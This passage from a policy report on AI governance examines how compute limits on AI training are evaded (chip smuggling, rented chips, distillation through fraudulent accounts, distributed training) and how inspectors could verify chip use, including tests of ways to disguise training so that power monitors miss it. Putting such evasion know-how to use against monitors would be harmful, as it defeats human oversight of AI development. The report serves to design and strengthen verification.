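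The comparison is imperfect because these limits restrict only one side. American developers kept making stronger models, and Chinese developers could learn from them. If a cap bound every developer, none would have a much stronger model to copy.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the controls in October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the rate of data transfer to other chips. Nvidia lowered the H100's data transfer rate from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 and sold the result in China as the H800. A year later BIS replaced the limit on data transfer with one on performance density, the calculating speed for a given area of chip, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's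 calculating speed but faster memory, making it good for running models but poor for training them.

Naval designers had done much the same with cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them weakened models of this kind. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its competing Ascend 910B chips that year.

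The rules have also loosened at times. By November 2026 Nvidia could legally sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the H100, if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*.

### Smuggled and rented chips

In written testimony to Congress, the policy analyst Gregory Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, while the H800 could still be legally exported to China. Industry sources told him that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines before an inspection, so an inspector who only checked serial numbers against a list would have missed the smuggling.

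Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. Trade records are consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

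Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls, so these figures are not enough to calculate how much of the controls' effect smuggling cancelled. At the median estimate, China had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from legal and domestic sources. Smugglers replaced about 18% of the shortfall if China would have had 5 million without the controls, and about 55% if it would have had 2.5 million.

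Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies therefore rented chips in places such as Southeast Asia. Others may have bought them through foreign subsidiaries, a loophole that BIS closed with new guidance at the end of May 2026. One industry source estimated those purchases at hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Financial Express' *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips*.

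Rental and smuggling can be hard to tell apart from outside. Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, has bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia since 2023. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed broke export rules. The company says it takes its obligations seriously and has cooperated with inspections.

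### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls to rented chips. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

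The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of peak speed for a year, those chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

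The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share work as a unified whole. It also covers chips that a foreign data centre already owns if the data centre later rents them to a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos, so BIS will have to rely partly on what customers say they use the chips for.

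### What the controls caused

Smuggling and the weakened chips would not have existed without the controls. The controls' effect on rental is less clear, since companies everywhere rent computing power, but Chinese companies had an extra reason to rent it abroad.

Some recent Chinese models probably depended on restricted hardware. UnemploymentLabs, a nonprofit research group, examined the published weights of Chinese models for traces of the random numbers used to start their training. The pattern of these numbers depends on how many processing units the chip has. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that six models from four companies matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a licence for export to China. The method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

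The patterns identify the chips that created the starting weights, which makes it likely but not certain that the same chips did the training. They do not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), from the Vietnamese site Soha, reports that outside checks are still limited and that the newest models from Alibaba, Tencent and several others matched an older generation of Nvidia chips.

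More efficient training is the hardest response to attribute to the controls. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. The run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the computation used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 matched or beat on many tests. DeepSeek's engineers responded directly to the controls by devoting 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to moving data, largely to make up for the H800's slower links.

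The larger savings came from using only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion weights for each piece of text, and from calculating with 8-bit numbers. Both methods save money on any chip, and Google had published a model in 2021 that used the first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American rival Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the general trend in efficiency. He supports export controls, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the earlier history of these methods supports it. DeepSeek would probably have adopted most of them even without a shortage of chips, though the shortage may have led it to do so sooner.

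The controls did not stop Chinese developers from following the leaders. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller or Chinese companies might have taken the lead, but it is impossible to tell which from this average.

### Computation after pre-training

A developer whose initial training run is capped can put more computation into reinforcement learning. It can also let the finished model reason for longer or make several attempts at each question.

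DeepSeek's R1-Zero, described in January 2025, improved through both additional training and more computation per question. DeepSeek started from V3's pre-trained weights and used reinforcement learning without examples from a stronger model. This raised the share of correct answers on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. It took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of what V3 had needed. When the model answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer, the score rose to 86.7% without any change to the weights.

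A rule that counted only pre-training would therefore have missed most of this gain. But the test has just 30 problems, and a program can easily check the model's attempts because each answer is a single number. Many real tasks can't be checked this way. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that several models without reinforcement learning could solve at least as many problems as the versions trained with it, if they had enough attempts. In those cases reinforcement learning mostly made the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, which suggests that pre-training still sets much of the limit on what a model can do.

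An agreement could cover this route by counting all the training a model receives, including the computation that generates its practice attempts. If the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero ran at the same speed as V3's training, it used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow for further training of an older model. But developers would have to keep a full history of each model, and inspectors would have to check it.

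Computation used to run a model is harder to limit without hurting ordinary customers, because it is what they pay for. *The Closing Window* suggests that dangerous amounts might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. If so, inspectors could look for unusually heavy workloads there. This would not work for a model that is dangerous even when run on a few chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single small cluster can run it.

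### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, often including the reasoning behind each answer. The developer can skip much of the trial and error that produced the stronger model.

Distillation worked much better than direct reinforcement learning when DeepSeek tried both on the same Alibaba model, which had 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning brought the model's score on the mathematics competition to 47.0%. Distillation, which trained it on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, brought the score to 72.6%, close to R1's own 79.8%.

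A few examples can be enough to teach a model a narrow skill. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained another 32-billion-weight Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. Its score on the same competition rose from about 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they made it reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. That is a four-thousandth of the draft treaty's limit on further training, and 16 H100s is the largest cluster the treaty would let owners leave unregistered. A limit on computation low enough to prevent training of this size would be impractical.

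In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. The accusation comes from a competitor, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the three companies' models improved.

The rules that could help are those on access to the stronger model. Its owner could verify customers, limit bulk use and hide the model's detailed reasoning. These measures reduce customers' privacy, and hidden reasoning makes the model harder for independent researchers to study. The measures are useless once the model's weights are public, because anyone can then run it without going through the owner.

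### Training over many small sites

Chips in ordinary training exchange results after every step, which is very slow over the internet. For a model with 72 billion weights, one full exchange is about 144 gigabytes and would take 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Researchers at Google showed in 2023 that groups of chips could work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges with little loss of quality. Exchanging results every 500 steps would reduce the average delay in this example to just over two seconds a step.

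The largest public example is Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet and described in 2026. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. It performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. The method works, but the models it has produced so far are years behind the frontier.

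Someone who evaded a cap by spreading training across many small clusters would still need a lot of hardware. Even at the speed the drafters optimistically assume for a cluster of 16 H100s, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 1,000 clusters a year, with chips costing roughly $500 million. A state or a large company could afford that, but it would have to coordinate a thousand sites and keep them secret. Better training methods would reduce the number of clusters needed.

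*The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, because the simplest version of this method requires each site to hold the whole model. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to train a model of about 80 billion weights with the common method that stores 16 bytes per weight. Covenant-72B would just fit, so the limit would have to be lower to prevent a similar run. Governments could also lower the size at which clusters must be registered, but this would bring many universities and small businesses under inspection. Asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic is another option, though it would intrude on everyone's communications. Smaller hidden sites are also harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for them to fail before other parts of enforcement.

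The American rule on rented chips may already have a version of this problem. A company could rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated data centres and link them itself. The rule's wording may not settle whether BIS would treat them as "linked".

### Openly released weights

A developer who starts from public weights avoids the cost of the original training run. Both of the distilled models above started from weights that Alibaba had published. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months, so a developer can also start from a fairly recent level of capability.

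The release of a model's weights is very hard to undo. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive disk. An agreement could forbid the release of models above a certain level and cap further training of those already public. The ban on releases would be easier to check than the cap, because publication is visible. But universities, small companies and poorer countries rely on open models, and independent researchers use them to study safety. A ban would leave all of them more dependent on a few large developers.

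The United States has moved the other way. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the weights of some very large closed models, though it exempted published weights. The government never enforced it and formally removed it with the November rule.

### What governments could reverse

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI (August 2026), examines which developments would take away governments' ability to restrain AI later and rates 15 of them by how hard they would be to reverse.

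| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Almost impossible | Algorithmic progress; new methods and more computation at the time of use; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing its weights; releasing a model that can survive on its own |

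Most of the last group is information. Barnett argues that a government that had deleted a dangerous model could not prove it, because training ordinarily creates many copies of the weights on many chips. Chips are easier to recover, since a state that had hidden some could later agree to bring them out.

The ratings are less reassuring once the links between the developments are included. A state that refuses verification can change its mind a year later, but according to the paper, its refusal could by then have led directly to the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, which nobody could undo. Seven of the other 14 developments could lead directly to such training.

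These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, and some depend on what counts as reversal. For example, using more computation when a model runs is rated almost impossible to reverse. The knowledge of how to do this would be permanent, but if it needed large clusters, governments could still restrict it by limiting access to the hardware.

Barnett also argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Taken alone, that reasoning would justify acting at any time, whatever the harm. It is more persuasive for his actual recommendations, such as tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated, which would not halt anything. These would still have drawbacks. For example, his proposal to restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offer them cloud access instead would increase the power of the biggest cloud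 companies.

### Whether substitution defeats any limit

Even if substitution works as well as these examples suggest, a limit on computation may still be useful, depending on what it is for. Developers can combine the four routes, and each new method remains available once published. But preventing others from catching up is a much harder goal than preventing anyone from going beyond the present frontier.

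| Evidence | That followers can catch up despite a limit | That the frontier can advance despite a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Strong | Little, because the leaders were not restricted |
| Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts | Strong for checkable problems | Moderate, since neither needs a stronger model |
| Distillation | Strong for narrow skills | Weak, because it needs a stronger model to copy |
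| Training over many sites | Limited to models years behind the frontier | None so far |
| Open weights | Strong | Weak without a lot of further training |

A cap could therefore slow progress at the frontier even if it did little to stop other developers from catching up. Catching up would also be less dangerous, since there would be no stronger models to match.

Negotiators could allow for known substitutes by setting the ceiling lower. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the post-training improvements they examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than twentyfold. If models trained with 10^26 FLOP were dangerous, a ceiling of 5 × 10^24 would leave a margin for one twentyfold improvement. A margin for two such improvements, if their effects multiplied fully, would require a ceiling of 2.5 × 10^23, less than a tenth of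 the computation DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. Widening the margin would therefore soon rule out training runs like those already completed, and it would protect only against known methods.

The evidence is strong enough to rule out a fixed cap that counts only pre-training. It does not show that substitution would defeat a limit that also covered later training and the release of weights, if regulators lowered it as methods improved. They would have to adjust it faster than the United States has adjusted its chip controls. BIS took a year to address the H800 and four years to restrict rented chips. If training efficiency tripled each year, a limit left unchanged for four years would allow 81 times as much effective compute as it did at the start.

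## Checking what declared chips are doing

A limit on all the training a model receives can work only if inspectors can find out how owners use their AI chips. For chips on an official register, the owner has to prove that they did only permitted work during a given period. No owner could yet prove this to a rival government that expected it to cheat, but researchers have designed most of the procedure and started to test parts of it.

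### The claim

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem of checking declared chips into three claims: the owner did the work it declared, the work obeyed the rules, and the chips did nothing else. The third is the hardest to show, because an owner can let inspectors examine a permitted training run but has no equivalent way to show them that a forbidden one never happened. Whether the owner has other chips that it never registered is a separate problem.

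Visiting a data centre reveals little about what its chips are doing. Missile inspectors could judge an object by its size, but the same chips both train and run models, and a permitted training run may differ from a forbidden one only in its code and data.

Inspectors could determine what the chips are doing by reading everything in their memory, but no owner would agree to that. The memory holds the model's weights, the training data and customers' private questions, and some of the work may be military. An inspector who copied the weights would also have the capability that the agreement was meant to contain.

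### Re-running a sample of the work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the design that most later work builds on. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. An owner can therefore hand over the hash of a secret file and later prove that the file hasn't changed.

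For a training run, the procedure has five steps:

1. The owner keeps a record of the run, including its code, its settings, the data in the order used, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. It gives the inspectors hashes of this record.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses the work, copies the weights in the chip's memory and stores a hash of them. If the owner knew the moment in advance, it could load false weights just before.
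3. Inspectors choose some chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the stored hashes. The owner has to match each hash to a declared run. The inspectors then choose random segments of that run, each lying between two saved copies of the weights.
4. The owner loads the real files onto a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. These computers check the files against the hashes and repeat the chosen segments.
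5. The computers compare the new weights with the saved ones. The two sets should be close but not identical, since small irregularities in the hardware make even honest repetitions drift apart. The inspectors learn whether the segments matched and whether the run obeyed the rules.

Two rivals could share the trusted computers by dividing control of them, as Baker and colleagues describe. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, so they could rely on the results. The host would control everything that left the building, including storage devices and radio signals, so it could prevent its model weights from leaking.

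*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, in which a device at the data centre's connection to the outside world would hash all data going in or out. Inspectors could later pick some hashes and ask the owner to supply the original messages to a secure facility, which would check whether the declared work produced them. The hashes would travel as light through a splitter, so the owner could see exactly what the inspectors received. The device would not directly detect secret training inside the building, but it would make it hard to get the resulting model out. Nobody has built it yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

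### The sampling arithmetic

Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original work. Fortunately, a small random sample is enough to detect widespread cheating. If a share *p* of the recorded segments is false and inspectors re-run *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1% of the segments are false and inspectors re-run 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

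| Share of segments that are false | 100 re-run | 300 re-run | 1,000 re-run | 3,000 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The chance of finding a false segment depends on the share that are false, not the total number of segments, so 300 checks work as well for a huge data centre as for a small one. But 1% of a huge data centre's work can be a lot of computation. Running at 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, and 1% of that is about four times what DeepSeek used to train V3. To hide a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, the owner would need to falsify only about 0.08% of the year's records. Inspectors would then have to re-run about 3,800 segments for a 95% chance of finding a false one.

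That is still practical. If each segment were an hour's work by 1,000 chips, the year's records would contain 876,000 segments. Re-running 3,800 of them would take about 0.4% of the original computation, which 430 chips could do in a year.

The formula holds only if the owner hands over its hashes before it knows which segments the inspectors will choose, and the inspectors choose at random. The records must also cover everything the chips did, because a secret run that left no record cannot turn up in the sample.

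Finally, every forged segment must fail when the inspectors re-run it. If forged segments passed half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of exposing an owner who had falsified 1% of the records. If forged segments always passed, no number of checks would help. Honest segments must also pass almost every time. If one in a thousand failed because of hardware irregularities, inspectors running 300 checks would wrongly accuse an honest owner about 26% of the time.

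Inspectors must also decide how many chips to examine for stored fingerprints. By Shavit's calculation, a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year. If the owner had 100,000 H100s, examining 60 a year would give a 90% chance of catching such a run. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need to examine about 770. These figures assume that the run reaches at least twice the legal limit, since a fingerprint taken before the run reached the limit would not prove a violation.

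Shavit estimated that catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about ten times as many inspectors, and the world already has more than ten million AI chips.

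### What researchers have tested

The re-running step is still the weakest part of the design. Shavit adapted it from "proof of learning", a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for proving that a developer had trained a model. Other researchers soon found ways to make false records pass. An arms control version would have to resist a stronger opponent, since a cheating state would have the true records and might spend more on the forgery than on the original training. Shavit left this problem open, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates such proofs as needing research and development.

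Tests of electrical monitoring have gone better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work in 930 five-second samples. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Training was recognisable mainly by the weight update at the end of each step.

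They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69%. The program caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having seen examples of them. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but at least 98% of the time after Gargiulo and Kulp added another test. A chip's own software can report similar information without new equipment, but the owner controls that software and could forge the readings.

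In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a program only on the declared work and had it raise an alarm at anything else, so he did not have to anticipate every disguise. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The chip was in use for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours, so that false-alarm rate is less impressive than it sounds. There were no false alarms in that half hour, but such a short test cannot rule out a true rate of six an hour. Large data centres would need a far lower rate, because with 100,000 chips, even one false alarm per chip per year would mean about 270 investigations a day.

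The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the recording omits a permitted task, the alarm sounds whenever the chip does that task, so inspectors will notice the mistake. But if the owner corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training with no sign that it has failed. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training they have started themselves.

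Before these experiments, Scher and Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that identifying work from its power consumption would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state was trying to deceive the inspectors. The new results are encouraging, but they do not refute that judgement. Each experiment used only one chip, Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, and he did not adjust his disguises to defeat the detector. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, and a government trying to hide one could spend years studying the monitor.

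Power measurements and re-running are more useful together. Re-running confirms what the owner declared, and power measurements limit how much else the chips could have done. Suppose 10,000 H100s have 7.2 million chip-hours available in a month, and inspectors can account for 7 million. At 40% of peak speed, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours could perform about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but four months of similar gaps would exceed it, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time over the whole agreement instead of starting again each month.

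### Six layers

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. In its full form, each layer could verify an owner's whole claim by itself, so the owner would have to defeat all six to cheat without risking detection. The table compares the layers and also covers the inspectors and cameras that would support them.

| Method | Cost | Readiness | Risk to the owner's secrets | Dependence on the host's honesty |
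|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Very high if existing chips need replacing | Partly in use, but not secure enough against a state | Low if the features work | High, since the host holds the chips and may have made them |
| Devices that record network traffic | High; perhaps one for each chip | Designs only for the strongest versions | Low if only hashes leave | Low if the devices cover every connection |
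| Power sensors, combined with re-running | Moderate to high, including trusted computers | Sensors tested on single chips; re-running not yet reliable | Low for sensors; higher for re-running | Moderate, since the host supplies the records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Low | Ready | Moderate; narrow questions help | High, since the host can intimidate staff |
| Interviews with staff | Low | Ready | Moderate; narrow questions help | High, since staff can agree on a false story |
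| National intelligence | High, but states already pay for it | In use | High, since spies may take more than evidence | Low |
| Inspectors and cameras | Moderate | Ready | Moderate | Moderate, since the host has to grant access |

Features inside the chip could give inspectors the clearest view. "Secure boot" allows only approved software to start, so it could force a chip to record its work. "Confidential computing" lets a chip run an agreed test on data that the tester never sees. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run safety tests with Anthropic in a pilot project. But these features have a poor security record. According to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 weaknesses in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these and related technologies. A host government would also have unlimited physical access to the chips. Replacing four million H100s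 at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the new chips might have flaws too.

External devices avoid some of these problems because inspectors can fit them to existing chips and can prioritize security when choosing designs and manufacturers. However, inspectors would have to infer a chip's activity from outside measurements, so measurement error could hide small violations. The best network devices would also need to intercept traffic between individual chips, which would mean redesigning some of the hardware around the chips.

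Scher and Thiergart suggest an external measure to prevent large training runs rather than detect them. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly but give each group only a slow connection to anything else. Text answers would fit through the slow connection, but the much larger updates that chips exchange during training would not. This limit would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. It would be less effective against training methods that exchange results less often, so inspectors might need to tighten it over time. Another option is to place a secure processor, sealed against tampering, beside each AI chip to compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

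The layers that rely on people are the easiest to start, because large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But a government could assign secret work to a much smaller, closely watched group, especially as AI systems do more of the engineering. Interviews and whistleblowers would work best as a check on the technical layers, since tampering with thousands of chips or sensors would also take many people.

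### How long preparation would take

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. The countries would install simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres. They would also build one data centre that all parties had inspected and trusted, where computers could check sensitive records without revealing them.

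They reached this conclusion under four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better methods rapidly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that future treaties regulate even that work in detail. If some of these assumptions are wrong, verification should be easier. But the estimate also depends on the five years of effort, which no pair of rival governments has begun.

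Countries could start sooner if they accepted more intrusive inspections. Scher and Thiergart say most of the technical mechanisms need years of research and development, but physical access can often substitute for them. An agreement could begin with resident inspectors, cameras and interviews, and later replace some of them with sensors and trusted computers. Chip owners would have the least privacy in the early years, when governments trusted each other least, so such an agreement may be harder to negotiate than to carry out.

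### Switching chips off

If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the fallback is to switch the chips off. Baker and colleagues list temporary pauses of computing clusters among the possible responses to ambiguous evidence, after requests for an explanation, focused investigations and more intrusive checks. An agreement could also require chips above a certain number to stay off by default until their owner proved what they would be used for.

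Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is computing. Ten thousand H100s together draw about 10 megawatts, so switching them off should cause an obvious drop at the meter. Inspectors could disconnect the cables, seal the racks and leave cameras to watch them. They would not need to see any weights, data or customer records.

Switching off all the chips harms everyone who was using them for permitted work. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million. If they have a useful life of six years, leaving them idle for one year wastes about $50 million, not counting lost revenue or harm to customers. Inspectors could reduce this loss by switching off only enough chips to match the unexplained use. In the earlier example, the unexplained 200,000 chip-hours a month equal about 280 chips running continuously, less than 3% of the total.

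Because a shutdown costs so much, a single alarm from an experimental sensor should not be enough to shut down a data centre. But the threat of a shutdown would give an owner a strong reason to keep good records and let inspectors check them. A shutdown is also easy to reverse, since an owner could break the seals and quickly restart its chips, and inspectors could only report it.

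## Undeclared capacity and breakout time

A government could follow every rule on its declared chips and still train a forbidden model on chips it had never declared. The danger depends on how many chips it could hide and on its breakout time, the time it would need to reach the forbidden capability after it began violating the limit. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where the concept shaped the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action.

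### The one-year margin in the Iran deal

For Iran, breakout time meant the time needed to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and bombs use uranium with about 90%. Analysts often assume that one bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium at that level, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020).

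Breakout time therefore depended on how much enrichment work remained and how fast Iran's centrifuges could do it. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the effort of enriching it to 90%. Centrifuges that would take ten months to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium would take only about one month starting from 20% uranium. Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran had more than 10,000 centrifuges running and nearly enough 20% uranium for one bomb, so its breakout time was two to three months.

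The 2015 deal limited both the stock of partly enriched uranium and the number of machines.

| What the deal limited | Level | Planned duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Enrichment | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms of gas at 3.67% | 15 years |

Iran also had to dismantle more than 13,000 other centrifuges and store them under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitoring, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*. Together, these limits raised breakout time to about 12 months. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) describes 12 months as a U.S. negotiating goal, which officials used to compare possible limits and later to defend the deal at home.

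The first limits were due to expire in January 2026, so breakout time would have started to fall then even if everyone had complied. The estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. American intelligence agencies had long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, an approach that the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls a "sneak-out." The one-year figure was therefore for the route to a bomb that the agencies considered less likely, and the deal relied on inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect any secret plants.

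### Experience that remained

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by June 2020 estimates of its breakout time had fallen to three to six months. In March 2022 an American official put it at as little as one week.

Iran also learned to operate more advanced centrifuges. State Department officials concluded that even if Iran returned to all the original limits, its breakout time would be less than a year. Inspectors could have sealed the new machines in a warehouse, but Iranian engineers would still have known how to build and run them. An AI agreement would face the same problem if it let a party temporarily exceed the limit. The party could hand back its extra chips but keep the better training methods it had developed on them.

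### The end of the deal

The UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal included a "snapback," a veto-proof procedure for restoring earlier UN sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started it on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned 30 days later, along with a UN ban on Iranian enrichment. The *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) called this illegal and insisted that all restrictions under the resolution would end on 18 October.

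By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants, in June 2025, and the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors. The inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites later that year, but a second war began in February 2026. By November, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), the only site they had visited in the previous three months was the Bushehr power plant. Before the 2025 attacks they had inspected sites almost daily.

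The IAEA can no longer verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, or of 8,599.6 kilograms at lower levels. It also doesn't know exactly where one enrichment plant is. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). Iran objects that the United States could use the inspectors' information to choose new targets. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the pro-government Iranian outlet ABNA, sets out this argument at length.

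Outsiders can't calculate a reliable breakout time for Iran without knowing how much uranium and how many working centrifuges it has. This uncertainty doesn't prove that Iran is building a bomb, and in March 2026 the US director of national intelligence testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

### Finding unregistered chips

Inspectors looking for hidden AI chips would start with sales records. Epoch AI has traced all except about 4.5 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the total, or roughly three million chips, to specific data centres. That project covered only the largest sites, so a government with access to company records could locate many more.

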